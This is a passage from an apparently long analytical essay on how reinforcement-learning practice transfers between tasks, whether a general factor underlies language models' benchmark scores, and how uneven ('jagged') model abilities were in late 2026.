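The symbol ∝ means the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The exponent *c* measures how much the model's internal representation of *y* overlaps with that of *x*. If *c* is 0, practice on *x* has no effect on *y*. With many practised problems, each contributes its own multiplier.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can derive an answer step by step, search all the cases, or recall the answer from memory. It practises a mathematics problem that only derivation solves. It is then tested on a mechanics problem, which also needs derivation, and a question about who wrote a line of poetry, which needs recall. Both new tasks have *c* = 1 and the same starting probabilities, and the model carries out every strategy perfectly.

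| Strategy | Practised problem, before | Practised problem, after | Multiplier | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derive | 40% | 80% | 2 | 30% | 72% |
| Search | 20% | 6.7% | 1/3 | 20% | 8% |
| Recall | 40% | 13.3% | 1/3 | 50% | 20% |

The model's success on the mechanics problem rises from 30% to 72%, while its success on the poetry question falls from 50% to 20%. If the poetry question resembled the practised problem half as much (*c* = 0.5), success on it would fall to 35% instead.

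The model predicts that, after very long practice, only the strategies with the highest total for a new task will remain. A strategy's total is the sum of the similarities between the new task and each practised problem the strategy solves. In the example, only derivation remains, so success on the mechanics problem reaches 100% and success on the poetry question drops to zero.

This also explains how Pass@1024 can rise or fall even when no strategy appears or disappears. A model that solves a problem on 20% of tries will almost always solve it at least once in 1,024 tries, so the problem stops counting as solved only when the chance of success per try falls to roughly one in a thousand. If practice raises that chance from 0.01% to 0.2%, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 tries rises from about 10% to 87%.

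The same reasoning might explain why learning from demonstrations did more damage than RL in earlier experiments. RL strengthens every strategy that solves a practised problem, while demonstrations strengthen only the strategy shown. When Gemma and Qwen learned from solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen on 10. The researchers suggest that Qwen got worse on fewer tests because the teacher's strategies were closer to those it already tended to use.

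### What the strategy model assumes

The proofs require that all tasks share one fixed list of strategies, that the internal features determining how similar two tasks look don't change during training, and that the practised problems don't overlap with one another. They also require a weak training penalty for drifting away from the base model. Calculating success on a new task further requires that practice does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on that task.

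Real training changes all the weights, so features change too. The assumption about carrying out strategies also looks doubtful. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which RL on mathematics mostly made models better at executing solutions they could already plan, while poor planning held them back on unfamiliar problems. If better execution carries over, a model could improve at a new task without choosing a different strategy.

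The most important assumption is that the list of strategies is fixed, because the dispute is over whether RL can add new ones. The proofs show that reweighting old strategies is enough to produce gains, losses and changes in Pass@N, but they don't show that nothing else happened in Qwen and Gemma. The count of strategies doesn't settle the question either, because it covered only Qwen, on six tests where its Pass@1 had risen. Nobody counted strategies on the tests where Qwen got worse, such as instruction following, so the claim that practice suppressed the strategies those tests need remains a guess.

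### Recombining practised skills

A model could gain new abilities by combining the skills it already has, without learning new ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks involving operations on data structures, which are ways of organising information in a computer. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 into a list at position 2. A combined task would give the model a list and a series of insertions and deletions, and require only the final result.

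One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct practised single-skill tasks and another practised combined tasks, both using GRPO for the same number of steps. The copy trained on single skills improved at them but gained little on combined tasks. The copy trained on combined tasks improved at those and did about as well as the other copy on single skills. The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches whose results had to be merged. On these tasks, the accuracy of the copy trained on single skills fell to almost zero as the problems grew longer, even though it performed each separate step almost perfectly.

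Part of the explanation is that errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. He and colleagues also prove a bound that takes into account how well the practice matches the real task. If *ε* is the error rate on single skills, then

chance of failing the combined task ≤ *C* × *ε*,

where *C* is at least the number of steps and grows when the situations that arise mid-task were rare in practice. For a 20-step task with *ε* = 1%, the bound is 20% at best. If the combined task involves choices that single-skill practice never includes, such as which branch to work on next, then even a perfect score on single skills guarantees nothing.

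Other experiments disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has practised only separately. *Primitives and Paths* describes one in which models first learned functions such as *f* and *g* separately, and RL then helped them compute *f*(*g*(*x*)) and apply the skill in new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models over as many as 512 tries. When a model began with the component skills, RL led it to solutions that the model before RL did not match. When it had already memorised the combined tasks, the model before RL caught up within 32 tries, so RL had only made it more reliable.

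*Select and Improve* (2026) found the opposite for chains of algebra problems. RL extended a model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen some two-part examples. A model that had the separate skills but had seen no examples of combining them did not improve. The kind of combination may also matter. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL helped their models handle more numbers and unfamiliar arrangements of steps, but the models stayed weak on some lopsided arrangements.

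Models gain much less when the new task needs an operation they have never practised. He and colleagues trained a model to build binary search trees, which store numbers so that smaller values go to the left and larger ones to the right. They then tested it on KD-trees, which organise points on a plane in a similar way. Building a KD-tree requires splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension, which the model had not practised. The training improved its results on KD-trees only slightly, and training directly on KD-trees helped much more. The trained model also did only modestly better than the base model when the researchers reworded the familiar search tree task as a schedule of clinic appointments.

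### Reasoning that depends on familiar forms

The clinic result suggests that a model may know a method but fail to apply it when the problem looks different. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that this is a general weakness of models that learn to reason by predicting text. In their example, a model that reads sums such as 5 + 3 = 8 and 2 + 1 = 3 can lower its prediction error by learning which symbols usually follow one another, without learning addition.

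To test this, Han and colleagues asked six models to write simple programs in Brainfuck and Befunge, two deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and Befunge programs run in any direction across a grid. The prompt explained all the rules. In Brainfuck, five of the models each printed a two-letter word at most 13% of the time. OpenAI's o1, which had received much more RL, managed 64–71%, and it copied a five-character input 95% of the time. But it sorted a five-item list correctly in only 1% of attempts. In Befunge, o1 had no clear advantage over OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had received less RL for reasoning. Almost every attempt at Befunge's two harder tasks failed, but one task had a single test item and the other had 15.

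Sharma and Chopra (2026) ran a larger version, *EsoLang-Bench*, with newer models. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% of them in any of five strange languages, even with feedback from running its code. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. GitHub had about 685,000 projects labelled as Python and 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck, one of the five.

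This evidence for Han and colleagues looked weaker once models had better tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), models could edit files and run code any number of times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages. For Brainfuck, it mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly, though nobody had told it to. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27.

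The reasoning of these models therefore depended on a familiar form, but the strongest could translate an unfamiliar problem into that form themselves, which weaker models mostly couldn't. With written advice about the method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, but with ready-made Python helper code it solved 64. Even the models that had to write Brainfuck directly solved about a third of the problems, so being able to run code and correct mistakes also helped a lot. Stronger systems have come out since.

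Han and colleagues propose the more radical remedy of training models to reason by RL from the start, on artificial tasks with few symbols, before they learn language. Their main evidence comes from Go on a small board. A program that learned only by playing won 66% of its games against one that first imitated strong players and then learned by RL under a mild penalty for departing from what it had imitated. The play-only program won 92% when the penalty was stricter. Han and colleagues accept that both programs could end up equally good without the penalty and with unlimited training.

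They also fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion weights to pick out vectors at right angles to a given one. RL alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the model first learned from examples that gave only the answers, accuracy fell to 80%. That model had learned to answer immediately, so RL had no reasoning steps to improve. This shows that bad demonstrations can interfere with RL, but not that pretraining on text does the same.

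Later work has brought RL into pretraining. *RLP* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning that makes the next piece of a document more predictable, and *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) rewards it for predicting the next token correctly after reasoning. Both still need documents, so neither solves the shortage of records that worries Reed. The model trained only on artificial languages gives some support to the proposal for artificial tasks, but it learned by prediction, not reward.

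### What these accounts predict about far transfer

If practice mainly changes the choice of strategy, far transfer should depend more on shared methods than on shared subject matter. Mathematics practice should help a model review a contract when it needs to check every case that a clause leaves open. It should hurt when the model needs to ask the client what a term was supposed to cover, because mathematics practice makes such questions rare. To test this, researchers would have to list the strategies that suit a task, measure how often the base model uses them, and predict before training whether practice will help or hurt. So far, they have explained gains and losses only after seeing them.

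He and colleagues' results lead to a more pessimistic prediction about long jobs. A model that has practised bookkeeping, coding and customer service separately would not necessarily be able to run a company, because it would not have practised passing results from one task to another. The separate practice would also help little with decisions that none of those tasks involve. But they trained a model with 4 billion weights for only 30 steps. The strongest systems have practised many combined tasks, and nobody has run the same comparison on them.

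The programming experiments suggest that a model can do well in a domain it has hardly practised if it can turn the work into code and check the result. This would help AI with scheduling, data analysis and much of engineering without direct practice. It would help much less with persuading a jury, for the same reason that a simulated trial is poor practice for a real one. The prediction has had a fair test only in programming languages, where an interpreter shows at once whether the translation worked.

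## Is there a general factor behind models' scores?

Outsiders can't run transfer experiments on the strongest commercial systems, but they have those systems' scores on dozens of tests. Models that score well on one test usually score well on the rest, as we would expect if one general ability produced all the scores. Psychologists have debated for over a century whether the same pattern in people's scores is evidence of a general ability.

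### Spearman's inference

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. The usual measure of this tendency is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Spearman inferred from the positive correlations that a single hidden quantity, which he named *g* for general intelligence, contributes to scores on every test, alongside a factor specific to each.

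To state this exactly, put each test on a common scale with an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. A person's score on test *i* is then

*a*ᵢ × *g* + *s*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ, the test's loading, measures how strongly the test depends on *g*, and *s*ᵢ is unrelated to anything else. It follows that tests *i* and *j* correlate at *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test has one of 0.7, their scores should correlate at 0.56. Twelve tests have 66 correlations between them, and the theory has to reproduce all 66 from twelve loadings, so it could easily fail.

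Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. Few psychologists dispute this pattern, though many disagree about what causes it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the correlations, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes them. A psychologist can accept psychometric *g* without believing that such a capacity exists.

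### How to measure a general factor

Principal component analysis finds out how much of the variation in a table of scores a single number per model can reproduce. It works as follows:

1. Put every test on the common scale, so that each has a variance of 1 and *k* tests have a total variance of *k*.
2. Give each test a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that make these sums vary as much as possible between models, while keeping the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component.
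3. Divide the variance of the first component by *k* to get its share of the total.

Suppose that every pair of tests has the same positive correlation *r*. The best weights are then equal, so each is 1/√*k*, and the variance of the sum is 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.875, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5 = 90% of the variance in scores. If the tests were unrelated, it would explain 20%.

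The share also depends on the number of tests. With a correlation of 0.5 between tests, two tests give 75%, five give 60% and fifty give 51%, so percentages from test collections of different sizes are not directly comparable. Factor analysis, which is closer to Spearman's theory, excludes the variation specific to each test and usually gives a somewhat lower figure.

### What researchers have found in models

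Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models whose results appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models. Half of those with a known size had about 7 billion weights or fewer. The scores came from 12 tests of mathematics, reading, common sense and specialised knowledge. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, well above the human figure. A principal component analysis of the same scores would give at least 75%, by the formula above.

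Part of the difference from people probably comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the twelve were parts of one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with each other at 0.98 or more, so those three were almost the same test. None of the twelve tested spatial ability, which full human test batteries include. Ilić and Gignac also point out that models don't get tired or distracted, so their scores contain less of the random error that weakens correlations between people's scores. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned. This distinction is much like Chollet's between skill and the ability to acquire it.

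Later studies that include commercial models found factors at least as large. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 standard tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from July 2026 on 12 tests. The study had enough scores to include 421 model configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting, but only 96 had results on all 12 tests. Among those 96, the first principal component explained 79.4% of the variation. Both studies took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

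Zhu also asked whether tests that imitate paid work measure anything that academic tests don't. Four of the 12 tests were of this kind, and Zhu examined them in two ways.

For the structural test, Zhu checked whether the four had a factor of their own after adjusting for release date. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it was larger than random data would usually produce, and no second factor met that standard. For the predictive test, Zhu hid one of the four and predicted its scores from the other 11 tests. The plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and a set of three factors explained 81%.

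The two results therefore conflict on whether one number is enough. Zhu's explanation is that a second factor must be quite large to stand out from noise in a sample of 96, whereas a small gain in prediction can be reliable. Three factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight tests, so the gain was not specific to paid work. The gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but these fitted the data less well. On this evidence, skill at simulated professional work mostly rises and falls with skill at exams, and the scores contain a little more structure than one number can capture.

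### Did reasoning models break up the factor?

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues that the general factor has already peaked. He collected published scores on 14 tests for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half the cells in the table are empty. For the 19 models with scores on the same five tests, the first component's share of the variance is 90%, the figure in the worked example.

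Krakauer then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four tests: MMLU, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. He shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times to see what chance alone would produce. The last column gives the share that only one shuffle in twenty exceeded.

| Models released | Number of models | First component's share | Share exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
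|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | Not calculated |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculated |

Krakauer's explanation is that until early 2024 the labs all trained bigger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Afterwards they specialised in different things, such as long reasoning, tool use and code. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived in the last period.

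The 64% figure comes from four models, so it can't support this explanation. Four models can differ from their average in at most three independent ways, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. With seven models, shuffled scores exceeded 64% about one time in twenty, and with four they would do so more often. Krakauer could not run this check on four models and describes the result as provisional.

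The earlier drop has better support. On five tests, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. A fall like this can happen even if abilities remain as closely related as before. As the best models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together and small random differences matter more, which lowers the correlations. Zhu's 79.4%, from a much larger sample two years later, doesn't suggest that the factor has weakened sharply since.

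Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that progress on one kind of task now partly comes at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces most of this pattern, because a model that is above its own overall level on one test must be below it on others. For five equally correlated tests, each remaining correlation would be exactly −0.25. The positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school mathematics and programming (0.53) are more informative. They suggest two clusters of skills beneath the general factor, though 19 models is a small sample for finding them.

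### Newer models have more of everything

Human test-takers come from a fairly stable population, whereas an AI model from 2026 had more computing, more data and broader practice than one from 2023. Comparing models from different years would produce a positive correlation between almost any pair of tests, even unrelated ones. Epoch AI, which finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the tests it tracks, warns of this problem in its own figures. One of those tests has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on nearly anything.

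Researchers have tried to remove this effect. Krakauer found that release date accounts for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the test. After he subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's analysis, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a plausible range from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33.

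Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied a large collection of open models and concluded that the dominant factor in their scores seems to be a proxy for size. According to Zhu's summary, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with the number of weights at 0.54, so size mattered but left most of the differences between models unexplained.

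A large factor remains after all these corrections, so release date alone doesn't explain it. But the corrections can't remove every difference in resources. Two models released in the same month may come from companies with very different budgets, and the richer company can buy more computing power, data and RL environments. The corrections may also remove too much, because if a real general ability has been growing, subtracting the trend over time subtracts part of that ability. Zhu accepts that the part linked to release date contains real progress.

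### A dominant factor without a general ability

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that Spearman's pattern could arise without a general ability. On his account, the mind has a great many small, independent components, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If the samples are random and the components equally important, a test that uses a fraction *p*ᵢ of them and a test that uses a fraction *p*ⱼ will correlate at about

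√*p*ᵢ × √*p*ⱼ.

This has the same form as Spearman's *a*ᵢ × *a*ⱼ, so the correlations fit both theories equally well. If every test drew on a random half of the components, the tests would correlate at about 0.5, close to the average correlation between people's test scores.

Tests of language models probably overlap in this way. A physics exam and a contract-law exam both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of a long question and state a final answer in the expected form. In the transfer experiments, practice on almost any graded task seemed to improve some of these skills, which raised scores in unrelated subjects.

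A dominant factor can appear even without any overlap. Imagine five tests, each covering 35 skills, with no skill on more than one test. A model's score is the share of a test's skills that it has practised, and practising a skill improves that skill and nothing else. Developers choose at random which skills to train. The oldest model has practised 20% of all skills, the newest 90%, and the others are spread evenly between. Two tests then correlate at

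*V* / (*V* + *W*/35).

Here *b* is the share of skills a model has practised. *V*, the variance of *b* between models, is 0.041. *W*, the average of *b*(1 − *b*), is 0.207 and measures how much luck affects which skills a model has. The correlation is 0.87, and the first component's share is 90%.

| Share of skills practised, oldest to newest model | Correlation between tests | First component's share |
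|---|---|---|
| 20% to 90% | 0.87 | 90% |
| 70% to 90% | 0.43 | 54% |
| 70% for every model | 0 | 20% |

The strong version of Reed's premise is exactly true in this imaginary world, where every transfer ratio is zero. Yet the scores have a general factor as large as the one Krakauer found in real models. The second row shows that the factor shrinks when the models are more alike, although they learn in the same way. This is another possible reason for the drop Krakauer found within short periods.

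We can just as easily invent a world in which one real ability produces the same correlations. Suppose each model has a single level of ability, and its score on each test is that level plus some random noise. With the right amount of noise, the tests again correlate at 0.87. Since both worlds produce the same correlations, we can't tell which one we live in by analysing the correlations.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes this argument about real data. It contrasts a "deep" world, where there is a single general ability, with a "contingent" world, where developers must work on each ability separately and do so because customers want models with many abilities.

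Epoch AI's own analysis found one component that captured about half the variation in scores, and a second that was only just distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on the second were good at operating computers but relatively weak at images and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so the component was called "Claudiness". The essay treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The evidence is only slight because a developer could also emphasise one area in a world with a strong general ability, just as a fit runner can still run better than they swim.

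Another limitation of factor analysis is that it explains only differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. The ADeLe Team, which developed a method for predicting models' performance, makes this point in a post. For example, every model failed at laundry in Artificial Analysis's robot test, so adding that task to a set of tests would add no variation for the factor to explain. A factor that accounts for 80% of the variation on a set of tests is therefore weak evidence about how general the models are outside that set.

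### Predicting scores on new tests

A factor that predicts how a model will do on a new test is useful whatever causes it. In Zhu's data, a plain average of 11 tests explained 77% of the variation in scores on a hidden test of simulated paid work, so a company choosing between models could learn a lot from the average. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines scores from many tests into one number and converts that number into an expected score on each test.

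The general-ability view is therefore useful for predicting scores, even if it is wrong about the mechanism. In the imaginary world of 35-skill tests, the average of the five scores would explain about 85% of the variation in scores on a sixth test of the same kind. The average measures how widely a model has practised, and a model that has practised widely has probably practised the skills on the sixth test too.

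A single number isn't enough to predict which questions a model will get right, however. ADeLe, introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), tries to do this by describing the questions as well as the models. It uses 18 marking schemes, each for one kind of demand that a question can make. Eleven cover mental abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, five cover branches of knowledge, and the other two cover how much work the question involves and how unusual it is. A language model used these schemes to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, giving each question a level from 0 to 5 or more on every demand.

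Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1. A model's ability on each dimension is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with a level of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4, however much it knows. For each model, they also trained a program to predict whether the model would get a question right, based on the question's demands and how easy the answer is to guess.

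Zhou and colleagues scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.81 on tasks the program had never seen, where a language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the question scored 0.79. When they held out entire benchmarks, the figure fell to 0.75, and it fell most for the models trained to reason at length.

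Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, describes the method in its article *ADeLe* as about 88% accurate on new tasks, which seems to overstate the result. In the 2025 paper, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on unseen tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct.

These results show that a question's demands are a good guide to whether a model will answer it correctly, but they don't establish that models have 18 separate abilities, because people chose the dimensions in advance. Zhou and colleagues also found that six dimensions predicted success about as well as all 19 (the 18 demands plus guessability). There is some sign of breadth, since models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, as expected, but also at questions about what other people know or intend. However, the battery has only about 300 questions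 of that last kind, and nobody outside the labs knows how much the commercial models had practised on similar ones.

"Unseen" tasks in these experiments are new to the prediction program, but the model may well have practised them. Most of the questions come from published tests in subjects that developers care about. ADeLe's closest measure of practice is its scale for unusual questions, which rates how common a question seems, not what was in a model's training data. The predictions could therefore fail on tasks that a model hasn't practised. In the imaginary world, if a sixth test covered skills that no developer had chosen to train, the newest model's other results would predict a score of around 90%, but it would score zero.

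Epoch AI suggests looking for a test of something models have not met in training and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders can't easily identify such a test.

Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. The models' overall results had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks, which favours a general ability. But scores on one part, abstract puzzles presented as images, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. With ten models, that figure is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

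## Do the gaps in models' abilities fall where practice is missing?

A general factor summarises what models' scores have in common, so it leaves out where a particular model is weak. If skill comes from practice, models should be weakest at the tasks they have practised least. Testing this requires a measure of how uneven a model's abilities are, and a way to judge which tasks are easy to practise without relying on how well models do them.

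### What "jagged" means and how to measure it

*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), traces the word "jagged" to a 2023 study of office work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. That study found that how hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor and co-author of the study, explains in Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick* that the "jagged frontier" means AI is good at some things you wouldn't expect and bad at others. Karpathy applied the word to the models themselves in 2024, calling the pattern "jagged intelligence". Hans Moravec made the same observation much earlier, pointing out in 1988 that reasoning was easier for machines than perception, which people do without effort.

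Morris and colleagues propose measuring jaggedness relative to human performance. For each test, they compute a *z*-score by subtracting the average human score from the model's score and dividing by the standard deviation of human scores. A model that matches the average person gets 0, and one that is two standard deviations better gets 2. They limit *z*-scores to between −3 and 3 so that one hugely superhuman skill doesn't dominate the index. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's *z*-scores across all the tests.

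Their worked example uses a mathematics contest, the AIME, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

A jagged profile is different from a low average. A model that scores one standard deviation below the average person on every test has an average of −1 and an index of 0. A model that scores three standard deviations above the average person on half the tests and one below on the other half has an average of 1 and an index of 2. The second model is at least as good as the first on every test, but its profile is far more jagged.

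The choice of tests produces part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91, which weakens it as evidence that models are becoming more even. The AIME has only 15 problems, so the highest possible *z*-score is 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, whatever its other abilities. Morris and colleagues intend the example only to illustrate the method.

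### The profile in late 2026

Models are strongest in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were settled in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had settled between 1992 and 2025. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago.

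The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of 4,000 open problems it had posed to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by a publicly available model. Only 21% are counterexamples, so the model wasn't simply good at searching for them. The mathematician Gowers (2026) had already rejected that idea in August, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, and could find no crisp way to classify the problems that models solve.

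In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, however, Ord argues that mathematics also involves choosing what to prove. The statements that would fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so even a machine that proved a theorem every microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one. Like mathematicians, it would have to find good questions without generating most of the bad ones. Ord adds that a yes-or-no question contains all but one bit of the information in the theorem that answers it. Ord thinks there is very little evidence either way about whether models can find good questions, because no good test exists.

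Working mathematicians notice the same unevenness on a smaller scale. *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (dynomight, 2026) estimates a productivity gain of about 50%, even though AI can often do in minutes what used to take hours. AI is still pretty bad at some of the other steps, such as coming up with theorems, writing and reorganising, which limits how much faster the whole job can go.

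The best recent description of models' abilities outside mathematics and code is *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick's account on One Useful Thing of testing Anthropic's newest public model in November. Mollick defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. When asked to turn a tiny keyboard into a games console, it read the code of the programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games at the first attempt. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, also says its business plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had handed it in.

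The remaining gaps were in taste and judgement. Fable wrote a study of what happens to company registrations when governments change the fee, and on a first read it was better than Mollick would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it ran to 182 pages, because Fable answered each criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Similarly, when Mollick told a team of Fable agents to stop building 3D worlds and polish the ones they had, they wrote themselves an 87,000-word rulebook, according to 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026).

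### What the practice account predicts

If practice explains this profile, several things should be true:

1. Models are strongest where text records the work itself and a program can grade new attempts.
2. Within one subject, the parts that nobody records or grades lag behind the rest.
3. A gap closes once developers find a way for models to practise the task, and otherwise stays open.
4. A task's difficulty for people matters little once we know how much practice models have had.

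The table compares some strong and weak tasks on the conditions in the first prediction.

| Task | Does text record the work itself? | Can a program grade it? | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | 372 results in one release |
| Calculations in theoretical physics | Yes | Yes, from the final answer | 49 of 50 research problems solved |
| Empirical research papers | Yes | No | Good doctoral work, but far too long |
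| Business plans | Partly | No | As good as a strong MBA team's |
| Posing mathematical questions | Rarely | No | Little evidence either way |
| Loading a dishwasher | Rarely | Yes, in a simulator | Five dishes in 90 attempts |

The order roughly matches what the practice account predicts. Where models have both records and automatic grading, they now match or beat leading specialists. Where they have records but no reliable grader, they seem to reach the level of a good student or professional. This suggests that imitation brings a model to about the standard of the work it has read, and that scored attempts take it further. But the middle rows are based on one reader's impression of a few outputs from one model, and a hand-picked list of tasks is easy to arrange in an order that fits the account.

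Few kinds of work are as easy to grade as a proof. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step without anyone having to understand the proof first. Singal recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann Proof* that the check took hours, and that the organisations that maintain Lean and its library announced their full confidence in the proof a day later.

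The second prediction fits mathematics too, since journals rarely record how somebody chose a question and no program can grade the choice. In their interview, Patel and Sanderson discuss how a conceptual breakthrough can take a century to show its worth, which would make its eventual success useless as a reward for RL. Ord makes the same diagnosis but allows that models may have picked up the skill incidentally, during pretraining or while learning to prove things. The practice account is consistent with this gap, but the gap lends it little support because nobody has measured it.

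It does worse on two other points. Journals are full of concise papers, so a model that had learned from records ought to know roughly how long a paper should be. A defender could reply that a published paper doesn't show what its author cut, or that graders notice a missing analysis more readily than an unnecessary one. Both replies are plausible, but a defender could make a similar reply about almost any failure.

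The account also doesn't explain why a model proves one theorem but not another. Lean can check a proof in any branch of mathematics, yet OpenAI's model produced nothing publishable on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. If the failures cluster in areas with a thin literature, that would strongly support the practice account. If they are spread evenly, something else determines which problems are hard for a model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not released data on which problems the model failed on.

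Models also succeed at some tasks without obvious practice. Fable reprogrammed the keyboard, although Mollick could find no public instructions for doing so. But it had presumably practised reading unfamiliar code many times, so this may be near transfer. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model also controls robots better on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do.

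### A puzzle that is hard to fail

Nobody outside the labs knows what Fable 5.2 has practised. Bhatia avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, so everything it had practised was on record.

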